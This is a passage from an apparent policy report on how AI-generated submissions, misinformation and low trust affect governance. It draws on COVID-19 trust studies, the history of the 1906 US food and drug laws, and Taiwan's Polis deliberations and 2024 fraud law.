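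In Australia, the financial complaints authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* quotes the authority as saying AI-written complaints sometimes contain irrelevant information or legal arguments that don't apply. The article doesn't report how much of the increase came from AI.

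### People who could not take part before

Some of this growth may be good news. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that public hearings favour people with free time and confidence and tend to exclude shift workers and non-native speakers. A father who sued with his son after drafting their complaints with AI told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for people like him, who speak English as a second language and have no legal training (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

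The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about European Union institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. The office believes this is partly because chatbots recommend it to people looking for help. It opened 77 more inquiries than in 2024, which suggests that some of the additional complaints had good grounds. But inquiries rose by only 19%, so a smaller share of complaints led to an inquiry.

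Evidence from the courts is less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. Those with signs of AI came more often from first-time filers and cited more law, which used to suggest that somebody had researched the case. However, courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win.

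The higher dismissal rate may reflect weak claims that people wouldn't have filed without AI, so it doesn't prove that AI made anyone's case worse. Even if only 5% of cases without lawyers succeed, the increase from 23,210 to 41,490 cases would produce about 900 more successes and 17,400 more failures a year. The counterclaim that AI widens access is correct about getting into court, but whether this leads to more justice overall depends on how quickly judges can deal with the weak cases without overlooking the strong ones.

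### Remedies and what they cost

AI can help officials read public comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on American rules, cites commercial software for sorting comments and a government laboratory's test of AI for reviewing them. In American federal rulemaking, agencies have to answer significant arguments, not count letters, so software that reduces 20,000 letters to a dozen arguments could save most of the work. But it could also drop the one letter from an engineer who knows why a valve will fail. Enríquez and colleagues note that AI summaries often under-represent minority views.

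Using AI to reject machine-written comments is riskier. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments come from a machine-written flood, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 900 flood comments and 450 genuine ones, so a third of the comments it removes are genuine. A looser filter would remove fewer genuine comments but let more of the flood through.

Identity checks would have stopped many of the fake FCC comments, and the Southern California district is considering a secure portal for comments. But checks may deter people without documents, or employees who want to report a problem anonymously. They also would not stop 20,000 real supporters from each sending a comment by clicking a button.

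Rate limits have the same weakness. The Scottish commissioner can now restrict a person to five live appeals and make any others wait, though he hadn't used this power when he announced it in June 2026. The cap would work against two people who send 120 appeals, but not against 120 people who send one each. It could also slow people who have good reason to use the law heavily. One critic of the cap, Benjamin Harrop, had several appeals open when a court found Scottish ministers in contempt for failing to comply with a ruling in one of his cases. Limits on access could also lower trust in government if they make people feel they have less of a say.

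Random selection prevents flooding by machine-written submissions because the organisers choose who takes part. Citizens' assemblies typically bring together 50 to 200 people, but they need facilitators, venues and payments for participants. They are also likely to miss people with rare knowledge. With 100 places for 17 million residents, an engineer who knows about a specific technical problem would have a 1 in 170,000 chance of selection. Online platforms where participants vote on one another's statements, as in Taiwan, can include many more people, but their operators still have to check that each participant is a real person.

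An agency could therefore use separate methods to measure opinion and to collect facts. The Southern California board could have surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen residents to learn how many opposed the rules, and read the emails only for their arguments. Using separate methods wouldn't help a court or records office, which owes each person an individual answer. But a records office can reduce requests by publishing documents people often ask for, and the ICO suggests using AI to identify those documents.

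## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test of governing with little trust

In 2020 governments needed the public's cooperation to control COVID-19, because the virus would keep spreading unless most people stayed at home, wore masks and later got vaccinated. Researchers recorded who complied and what followed in nearly every country, which makes the pandemic the best-measured test of link 3, the effect of trust on the capacity to govern.

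AI played almost no part in the pandemic, apart from the recommendation systems that chose what social media users saw. ChatGPT came out almost two years after the first vaccinations. The pandemic can therefore show what low trust does to a government, but not whether AI lowers trust.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections per person and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Most countries missed most of their cases, so the researchers used estimates modelled from deaths, hospital data, reported cases and antibody surveys. They adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses, and death rates among the infected for age, body weight, smoking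 and other risks. Then they tested, one at a time, whether measures of preparedness, health care, politics and trust were correlated with the remaining differences between countries.

Higher trust in government and higher trust between people were both associated with fewer infections. Trust in government was measured with survey questions about confidence in the national government, and trust between people as the share of respondents who agreed that "most people can be trusted".

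| | Trust in government | Trust between people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in infections explained | 7.4% | 16.5% |
| Fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| Uncertainty interval for that reduction | 5.7% to 17.8% | 24.3% to 51.4% |

The reductions depend on trust having caused the difference, which the study wasn't designed to establish. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with both kinds of trust included. Neither kind was associated with the share of infected people who died.

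In upper-middle-income and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, trust in government and trust between people were also each associated with higher vaccination, though the statistical evidence was weaker for trust in government. But when Bollyky and colleagues used smartphone data to measure how much people had reduced their movements, they reported a link only with low corruption, which is closer to a measure of trustworthiness than of trust. Trust between people also tends to be low where corruption and income inequality are high, and a study that tests each factor separately can't show which of them matters.

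Studies of individuals find weaker relationships. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations of trust with compliance, vaccine hesitancy and belief in conspiracy theories. An LSE article on the general effects of political trust reports that trust correlates more strongly with COVID-related outcomes than with voting or policy preferences. This supports the scholars who expect trust to matter most when a government asks for a sacrifice.

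A weak effect on individuals can still make a large difference to an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect two others if nobody followed the rules, and people who follow them never catch the virus. If 55% follow the rules, each infected person infects 0.9 others, and 1,000 new cases shrink to about 350 after ten rounds of infection. If 45% follow them, each infects 1.1 others, and 1,000 new cases grow to about 2,600, more than seven times as many as with 55% compliance.

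### What preparedness scores failed to predict

Before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first but went on to have the highest estimated death rate of any high-income country. Bollyky and colleagues found that neither the index nor the World Health Organization's own evaluations had a meaningful association with adjusted infections or the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low but kept both measures low. The researchers think the scores failed to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics, although their designers meant them to find gaps in a country's defences, not to forecast results.

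In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues defend the index, arguing that well-prepared countries looked worse in many studies because they counted more of their cases. By the end of 2021, about 5% of infections had been detected worldwide, but the detection rate was 28% in the high-income region and less than 0.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. After correcting for this, they found that a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in a country's first 100 days and 9.1% fewer in its first 300.

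The two teams may disagree because Ledesma and colleagues adjusted infections only for income and stopped before vaccines were widely available. Undercounting can't explain the difference, since both teams used estimates from the same institute that already correct for it. Preparedness may have helped most early on, although Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the reverse in the larger European Union countries and Britain, where higher scores went with more deaths at first and fewer by July 2021. Because the link between score and outcome changes direction with the month and the method, the score is a poor guide to whether a government can manage a crisis.

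### Trust within countries

Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems, because the people compared live under the same national government. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) examined the American states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022, adjusting death rates for age and underlying illness. If the share of people who trusted others was 10 percentage points above average, the death rate was 12.9% lower. Poverty had a stronger association, with a poverty rate 2.6 points above average going with 23.3% more deaths. The study also examined trust in the federal government but doesn't list it among the factors linked to infections or deaths.

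States where a larger share of residents had voted for the Republican presidential candidate had more deaths, but the governor's party made no detectable difference to infections or deaths. More doctors and higher health spending were associated with higher vaccination rates in states that voted Democratic but not in those that voted Republican, which suggests that medical capacity has little effect on people who have decided not to use it.

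In a 2020 study, Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov compared European regions using surveys of political trust from before the pandemic. When governments announced lockdowns in March 2020, people in high-trust regions cut their non-essential trips by more than people in low-trust regions. Since the surveys came first, good handling of the virus can't have produced the trust. But high-trust regions may also have had more people who could work from home, which could explain some of the difference.

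Higher political trust doesn't always come with higher compliance. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* reviewed 151 studies covering 62 countries, and 63 of the studies didn't find a straightforward positive link. Trust between people can even reduce compliance. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, describes an American study in which people in more trusting counties complied less if most of their neighbours opposed the rules.

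### Misinformation and vaccination

Correlations between trust and compliance don't show what effect bad information had. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba et al., 2021) describes a September 2020 experiment in which people in Britain and the United States saw either false or factual social media posts about vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered that intention by about 6 percentage points more than the factual ones. Other experiments found smaller effects, and the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

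A post's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. In a 2024 study reported by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested 130 vaccine headlines on volunteers, then used the results to estimate the effect of 13,206 links on American Facebook users in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more damaging per view, but they received only 0.3% of views. They lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines. One unflagged post, an accurate Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, got more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts together.

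Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, so the most useful evidence comes from a natural experiment that measured actual vaccinations. Casual viewers watch more of the channels that come early in the list, and cable companies put Fox News in different positions in different places. Some Fox News hosts attacked the COVID-19 vaccines. In *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022) used the differences in channel position to separate the effect of Fox News from the politics of the people who choose to watch it. In May and June 2021, an extra hour of Fox News a week in the average household led to between 0.35 and 0.76 fewer completed vaccinations per 100 people each week. CNN and MSNBC had no detectable effect. Fox News also had no detectable effect on flu vaccination in earlier years, which suggests that its coverage of COVID-19 mattered more than a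 general hostility to vaccines.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Just under 2 in 100 Americans completed their vaccination in an average week of those two months, so an hour of television would have prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of the total. The estimate applies to casual viewers, and the effect appeared only among people under 65 and faded at the end of June. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* considered more county characteristics over a longer period and found no consistent link with cable news. However, it controlled for votes in the 2020 election, which could hide part of the effect if Fox News also changed how people voted.

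All three studies connect information directly to compliance. None shows that people first lost trust in the government, and a viewer frightened by a story about a dead doctor may not have lost any. Bad information can evidently weaken a policy without first reducing trust in government (link 2).

### Compulsion, and trust in governments that were wrong

Some governments got results without relying much on voluntary cooperation. China's government closed cities and enforced quarantine. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the country had about 1 infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. Democracies also used compulsion. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Oklahoma, which had the fewest restrictions of any American state, would have had 32% fewer infections under California's restrictions, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 63%. They found no such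 link between restrictions and deaths.

France is a good example because its people have little trust in their government. In July 2021 President Emmanuel Macron announced that cafés and long-distance trains would require proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test, and more than 900,000 people booked a vaccination within about a day. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer later estimated that COVID passes raised vaccination in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, though not clearly in Germany or Denmark.

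Compulsion also has limits. The Chinese government found it easier to keep people indoors than to get the oldest vaccinated, and in November 2022 only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. After protests that month, the government dropped most of its restrictions, and the virus infected most of the population within about two months. A comparison that ends in September 2021 does not include these events.

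High trust helps a government get cooperation with its policies, but those policies can still be wrong. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* cites evidence that people who trusted their government saw the virus as less of a risk, and suggests that governments confident of their citizens' cooperation may have acted later or more mildly. Sweden relied largely on recommendations, which most people followed, and by the end of 2020 its recorded death rate was roughly ten times Norway's. An official commission later found that the government should have taken stronger measures early in the pandemic. Over the whole pandemic, though, Sweden had one of Europe's lower rates of excess deaths, so its approach wasn't clearly a failure.

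A different difficulty for the four-link chain is that link 3 concerns trust in institutions, while trust between people had the stronger association with infections, both across countries and among American states. *Attachment in the time of COVID-19* explains that trust in strangers would matter because precautions work only if most people take them, so someone who expects others to ignore them has less reason to make the effort. AI could damage this kind of trust, for example through scams that imitate relatives, but evidence that it damages trust in parliaments or electoral offices would be only weak evidence that it damages trust between people.

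### Trust after the emergency

Trust in many governments rose when the pandemic began, as it often does in national emergencies, but the gain was usually brief. Approval of Sweden's government jumped in the spring of 2020 and fell between April and September. The OECD suspects that a similar boost faded across its member countries after 2021. These swings are a reason for caution about the 177-country comparison. Some of its trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when people could already see how well their government was coping, so low infections may have raised trust as well as resulting from it.

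In the United States, trust in doctors fell by more than trust in the government had risen. In a 2024 study, Roy Perlis and colleagues found that the share of adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Those with less trust were less likely to be vaccinated. Measles vaccination among children starting school also fell, from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. School closures, missed appointments and looser exemptions contributed, but resentment of the COVID-19 campaign may also have made later public health campaigns harder.

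Governments can also win trust back during a crisis. Bollyky and colleagues credit this with helping to end the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to look for infected people by making daily visits to families who already knew them.

### Does epistemic security decide how a crisis goes?

Elizabeth Seger (2026), of the British think tank Demos, argues in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* that a society can't coordinate its response to a pandemic or a financial collapse unless it can collectively produce and use reliable information. People in an emergency must decide quickly whether to evacuate, withdraw cash or stay put, and if credible information comes late, rumours take its place. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of the English town of Southport in 2024, where official details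 about a violent attack came slowly, false stories about the attacker's identity spread, and riots followed.

The report is based on workshops held in September 2025, in which 30 experts developed four imaginary crises: a bank panic, a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system brought down by corrupted records, and a foreign power that cuts off digital services. They mapped how each crisis would unfold and where someone could interrupt it. The same seven remedies came up for all four crises, including local news, provenance records, and agreed procedures for online platforms in a crisis.

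The pandemic supports part of this claim. Doubts about vaccines lowered vaccination, and governments that detect one infection in 200 know very little about the epidemic they are managing. But "decides" is too strong. None of the cross-country studies measured the quality of public information directly. The closest measure in Bollyky and colleagues' data, an index of electoral democracy that includes freedom of expression and access to alternative sources of information, had no significant association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. China reprimanded doctors who warned about the virus and still kept infections very low for nearly three years. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, states that inaccurate information degraded trust in health authorities and slowed the public response. The Facebook study suggests a more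 awkward problem, because the story that spread furthest was accurate.

Imagining a crisis helps find weak points, but it can't show how likely the crisis is. A scenario that needs five events in turn, each with an even chance once the previous one has happened, has about a 3% chance of occurring. Seger says that similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of the pandemic and events like those in Southport. Judging that record also requires knowing how many of their scenarios never happened.

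Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, makes an older version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. She argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising, without claiming that information is getting much worse. One pandemic can't test this, but faster crises are a plausible reason for the rise. Health officials had months to answer rumours about vaccines, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

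### Mass compliance and a political mandate

The 12.9% and 40.3% in the table can't be used to estimate how much low trust would weaken AI regulation. Controlling a pandemic takes daily cooperation from millions of people, but rules for advanced AI would directly bind a few developers, and perhaps the firms that supply their chips and data centres. An inspector with legal powers can examine a developer's safety tests whether or not the public trusts the inspector.

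Having few companies to regulate also makes each company's compliance more important. In the epidemic example, infections fell even though 45% of people ignored the rules. But if one of five AI developers breaks a rule, it may cause all the harm the rule was meant to prevent, even if the other four comply. The regulator then has to detect the violation and stop it, and its ability to do so depends more on expert staff, access and money than on public attitudes.

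Governments need the public's consent mainly for their mandate, the political backing to pass a law, fund it and keep it once its drawbacks appear. They lost some of that backing during the pandemic. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021. The next health officer in those states will have less authority even if every resident is willing to cooperate. An AI regulator could lose its powers in the same way after one unpopular decision or a successful campaign against it.

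It is much less certain how far such a mandate depends on trust. The closest evidence is Devine's pooled research, which found only a very weak correlation between trust and views on immigration policy. Distrust can also help a regulator, since distrust of AI companies may lead people to support AI rules.

Rules about AI models that anyone can download are more like the pandemic case, because enforcing them could mean influencing what thousands of users do. An emergency involving a widely used AI assistant would also be more like it. If the assistant were compromised, a government might have to ask millions of people to stop using it the same day, and many of them would ask the assistant whether the warning was real.

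## Rules built while information was bad: American food and drug law and Taiwan's fraud law

Two cases seem to contradict the claim that a society with poor information and low trust can't build good rules. The United States created federal food and drug regulation in 1906, when many newspapers depended on advertisements for fake cures. Taiwan passed a strict law on online fraud in 2024, ten years after protesters who distrusted their government occupied parliament. By contrast, many American health officers lost powers during the pandemic because the public and politicians had turned against them.

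### Food and medicine that buyers couldn't check

By the 1880s many Americans were buying food made by strangers in other states, and advances in chemistry had made cheating hard to notice. Dairies watered down milk, and manufacturers mixed cottonseed oil into lard sold as pure. The encyclopedia entry *Pure Food and Drug Act* mentions "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps and hayseeds. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, the economists Law and Libecap (2006) treat this as a case of Akerlof's "lemons" problem, because buyers who couldn't detect additives couldn't reward honest producers. They found little evidence that such food poisoned many people, so most of the harm to buyers was probably financial.

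Patent medicines, which companies sold under brand names without a prescription, were more dangerous. Many contained alcohol or opiates. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated in 1905 that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year. The makers were among the most important advertisers in newspapers and magazines, and newspapers that depended on their money joined them in lobbying against regulation. Some advertising contracts let the maker cancel if the state passed a hostile law. Readers relied on these newspapers for warnings about the medicines, but the papers had a financial reason not to print them.

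But the press was improving in other ways. Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin found that only about one in ten big-city daily newspapers was independent of a political party in 1870, compared with about six in ten by 1920. Cheaper printing and postage also allowed national magazines to sell for less than ten cents, and their owners discovered that exposing scandals attracted readers. Lower publishing costs had helped spread advertisements for quack cures, but they also helped pay for journalists to investigate them. The 1906 law is therefore an example of a society with bad information making rules while some of that information was improving.

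### Why Congress acted in 1906

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906. Rival producers blocked most of them, because each side wanted a law that hurt the other. Makers of cream of tartar baking powder wanted rules against alum baking powder, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted rules against cheaper blends. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, but only half assigned enforcement to a particular agency. States also had little power over goods from elsewhere.

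Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, wanted his bureau to enforce a national law. He fed preservatives to volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad", and spoke to women's clubs about the results. He also helped Adams with a series on patent medicines that *Collier's* magazine began publishing in October 1905. Doctors reprinted the articles, and women's groups petitioned Congress.

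Law and Libecap tested whether this campaign mattered by comparing two Senate votes. About 32% of senators voted in March 1903 to take up a bill much like the eventual law, and about 71% voted for the law itself in February 1906. In 1903, senators from states that produced a lot of patent medicine were less likely to vote yes. By 1906 that link was too weak to distinguish from chance, while senators from states with a strong women's temperance movement had become clearly more likely to vote yes. Law and Libecap conclude that the exposés made it politically damaging to side with the medicine makers.

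This is plausible, but two votes are weak evidence. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that neither change between 1903 and 1906 is large enough to rule out chance. President Theodore Roosevelt had also started pressing his party to support the law. The 1906 vote can't have been a response to the book edition of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meat-packing plants, which came out a few days later. A socialist newspaper had already serialised the novel, but Adams' articles are the more likely influence.

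The novel's main effect was on meat. Sinclair wanted readers to care about immigrant workers, but they were more upset by his descriptions of spoiled sausage. The encyclopedia entry *Meat Inspection Laws* reports that the book cut sales of meat products almost in half, which can only be a rough estimate because national retail statistics did not yet exist. According to Klein's history of the episode, Germany and France banned American meat, and Britain stopped importing American canned meat. Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed much of what Sinclair had described. Roosevelt released a summary of their report and threatened to publish the rest if Congress didn't pass an inspection bill.

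The packers then accepted inspection, and some had come to want it. Suppose a packer sells 100 million pounds of meat a year at a profit of one cent a pound, and a scandal halves its sales, so it loses $500,000 a year. If inspection costs a tenth of a cent a pound and brings the buyers back, the packer pays $100,000 to recover $500,000. A packer can't win them back by calling its own meat clean, because its dirtiest competitor would say the same. The large packers had already backed an inspection law in 1891 because it helped them sell abroad. In 1906 they persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors.

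Roosevelt signed both laws on 30 June 1906. The collapse of trust in the market had made regulation easier, but nobody knows how much Americans trusted their government then, because no one ran opinion polls. The case is therefore good evidence that bad information in a market doesn't prevent good rules, but much weaker evidence about the effects of distrust of the state. Philippe Aghion and colleagues provide more useful evidence on that in a 2010 study, where they found that people in low-trust countries want more regulation even when they think their government is corrupt. Distrust can evidently produce demand for rules, but those rules may not be good if corrupt officials enforce them.

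### What the first law failed to do

The Pure Food and Drugs Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or falsely labelled food and drugs, but it did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe or effective. In 1911, in the case of a seller who had promised to cure cancer, the Supreme Court held that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not about its effects, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024). Congress responded a year later with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false cure claims but made prosecutors prove intent to deceive, so a seller could escape by saying he believed in his remedy.

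Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated patent medicines under the 1906 law, although these products were the reason so many people had demanded it. The bureau did better with food. It was small and had trouble winning in court, so it offered firms technical advice and certified their products. This worked where firms gained from a reputation for quality, as the meat packers did, but the maker of a worthless cancer cure had nothing to gain from an honest inspection.

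The bureau became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in stages between 1927 and 1931. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. According to Law's history of American food and drug regulation, their deaths broke years of deadlock in Congress. The 1938 law made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. They did not have to show that it worked until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe.

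| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Members of Congress start introducing food and drug bills |
| 1906 | Ban on adulterated and falsely labelled products |
| 1912 | Ban on false cure claims, if prosecutors can prove fraud |
| 1938 | Companies must show that new drugs are safe |
| 1962 | Companies must show that new drugs work |

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has explained how the agency gained more power than these laws gave it. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he describes how Wiley built support among doctors, chemists, journalists and women's clubs, groups that had little else in common. No single industry or party could easily isolate a bureau with such varied supporters. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA's later authority came from what doctors, companies and politicians believed about its competence and its willingness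 to protect patients.

Two episodes contributed a lot to that reputation. In 1937 FDA staff tracked down 234 of the 240 gallons of the poisonous elixir. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States by repeatedly asking the company for better evidence. People could understand both stories without a careful press, because the agency had done something useful and the results were easy to see.

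The reputation wasn't always deserved. Some historians think Wiley favoured the makers of straight whiskey and of food without preservatives. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules kept useful medicines from patients, though other researchers have disputed the size of this effect. Still, over half a century the agency became better at its job and more widely trusted at about the same time.

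### Taiwan after the 2014 occupation

In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A poll the previous autumn had put President Ma Ying-jeou's approval at 9%. By the end of 2014 the premier had resigned, and his successor wanted to change how the government made policy. According to Shareable, officials turned to g0v, a network of programmers who had been building clearer versions of government websites since 2012. The network launched vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online before officials drafted them.

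Its best-known case concerned Uber, which taxi drivers wanted to ban. In 2015 vTaiwan invited the public to discuss it on Polis, an American open-source program. Participants were less divided than the dispute suggested. For example, 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve their service. The government then wrote rules that let Uber operate with licensed drivers and insurance. But Uber left Taiwan for two months in 2017 after the government sharply raised fines on the company, and returned by working with licensed car-rental firms.

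Audrey Tang, a programmer from g0v, became a government minister in 2016 and led the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from 2022 to May 2024. Tang has often said that trust in government recovered from 9% in 2014 to more than 70% by 2020. But the first figure is one president's approval rating, a measure of what Easton called specific support. The second dates from when Taiwan had a different president and had kept out COVID-19 almost completely. Online deliberation may have contributed to the rise, but these figures are not enough to establish that it did.

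### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in a Polis conversation see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which removes the usual way of starting an argument online. The program records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a method for summarising many columns in a few dimensions, to place each person on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together. A clustering method called k-means sorts the people on the map into two to five groups.

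*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that Polis uses the groups to look for "group informed consensus", meaning statements that people are likely to approve of whichever group they belong to. Polis calculates this by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simpler bridging score, the lower of two groups' levels of support.

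Suppose 700 people like a ride-hailing company and 300 oppose it. One statement reads "Drivers shouldn't need a licence", and another reads "Every driver must insure passengers".

| | No licence | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the group of 700 | 95% | 70% |
| Support in the group of 300 | 20% | 65% |
| Support overall | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Lower of the two groups' support | 20% | 65% |
| The two groups' support multiplied | 0.19 | 0.46 |

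A majority vote would rank the statement on licences first, but both bridging measures rank the one on insurance well ahead because, under them, a large group's support can't make up for a small group's opposition.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested whether the winning statements won because they were too vague to offend anyone, and found that ambiguous statements did not bridge the groups. A vague proposal failed to reassure opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic.

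A more serious problem is that the program's design influences the result. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, instead of letting them build up during the conversation as Polis does, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could test. The program always looks for at least two groups, so it is poorly suited to detecting that a public isn't divided. By default, it also shows popular statements much more often. After ten votes, a statement everyone had accepted would get 121 times the weight of an otherwise equal statement everyone had rejected. Some of the agreement Polis reports may come from this weighting.

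*Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the Uber consultation, similarly criticizes Polis for sorting participants into supporters and opponents of Uber when their written comments were more nuanced. Polis can help officials find a promising compromise, but the number of camps on its map does not reliably show how a society is divided.

### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

By 2023 Taiwan had a severe fraud problem, and many scammers used fake celebrity endorsements. The Control Yuan, the state's watchdog, reviewed the causes in *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*. Telecom and online fraud cases passed 20,000 in 2023, a record. The watchdog partly blamed the government for not finishing the reforms it had begun after an earlier wave of fraud in 2008 and 2009, and for letting its laws fall behind technology.

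On 23 March 2024 the digital ministry held a citizens' assembly online. It had sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1%. From these the organisers chose people to match the population by age, sex and region, and added some digital professionals. The 447 participants met in 44 small groups on a Stanford University platform that managed speaking turns automatically. The assembly didn't use Polis. About 88% had been to college, so they were much better educated than most Taiwanese adults.

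This event had a broader subject than deepfake scam advertisements, though people often describe it as an assembly on those. According to the official results in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, participants discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves and how they should use AI to detect and label unreliable content. Tang's later accounts differ from the official record in several ways.

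| Tang's account | Official record |
|---|---|
| More than 85% were happy with a bundle of policies, and the rest could live with it | Separate survey questions and no reported vote on a bundle; 85.5% supported heavy fines for platforms whose use of AI harms information |
| Participants wanted platforms to pay for the full losses from scams | No reported question about losses from scams |
| The main recommendation was that advertisements carry a digital signature | Not among the reported survey questions or the three outcomes first announced |
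| The law regulated advertisements two months after the assembly | The cabinet approved a bill after seven weeks, and parliament passed it after sixteen |

Tang gives the approval figures and the timetable in one speech, and describes full liability and digital signatures in others. The published results don't show that participants voted for either of these ideas, though they may well have raised them in their groups, since a survey doesn't record everything people say.

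Deliberation also didn't create the support for strict rules. Before the discussions, 89.9% of participants favoured heavy fines, and that support then fell by 4.4 points. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%. People seem, reasonably, to have become more cautious after hearing the arguments against each proposal.

The law had several other sources. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that financial regulators had met Google and Meta about scam advertisements in March 2023, a year before the assembly. Taiwan's law on investment advice, amended in June 2023, already made platforms share liability if they failed to remove certain fraudulent advertisements. In its own report, the ministry says only that the assembly's views matched the cabinet's draft. The assembly may have given officials confidence that the public supported them, but Taiwan would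 probably have passed a similar law without it.

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024. It covers banks, cryptocurrency firms, telecoms companies and advertising platforms, according to Tseng and Yang in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. Large platforms must check who their advertisers are, remove fraudulent advertisements by a deadline and publish transparency reports. The government fined Meta twice in 2025, for NT$16 million (about $533,000) in total, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The fines were tiny for Meta, but they show that officials were willing to enforce the law.

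Tang, citing official sources, says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and calls the problem "all but solved". DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an article from an American defence institute, reports that losses from online scams in general fell by 50% in the first 12 months, or nearly $700 million a month. The dollar figure is hard to believe, because it implies that Taiwan had been losing about $17 billion a year, roughly 2% of its economy.

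A large fall in deepfake advertisements is plausible, since platforms control who can advertise. It's harder to say how much fraud the law prevented, because banks and the police tightened their own controls at the same time, and scammers can move from advertisements to private messages. Parliament evidently still saw a problem, because in December 2025 it increased the penalties and gave prosecutors more power to have suspicious accounts flagged. The amended law (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例*, 2026) also lets police tell banks who they think is being defrauded, so that staff can warn the customer. An independent evaluation would need to compare losses from scams the new rules covered with losses from scams they didn't.

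### Does deliberation raise trust?

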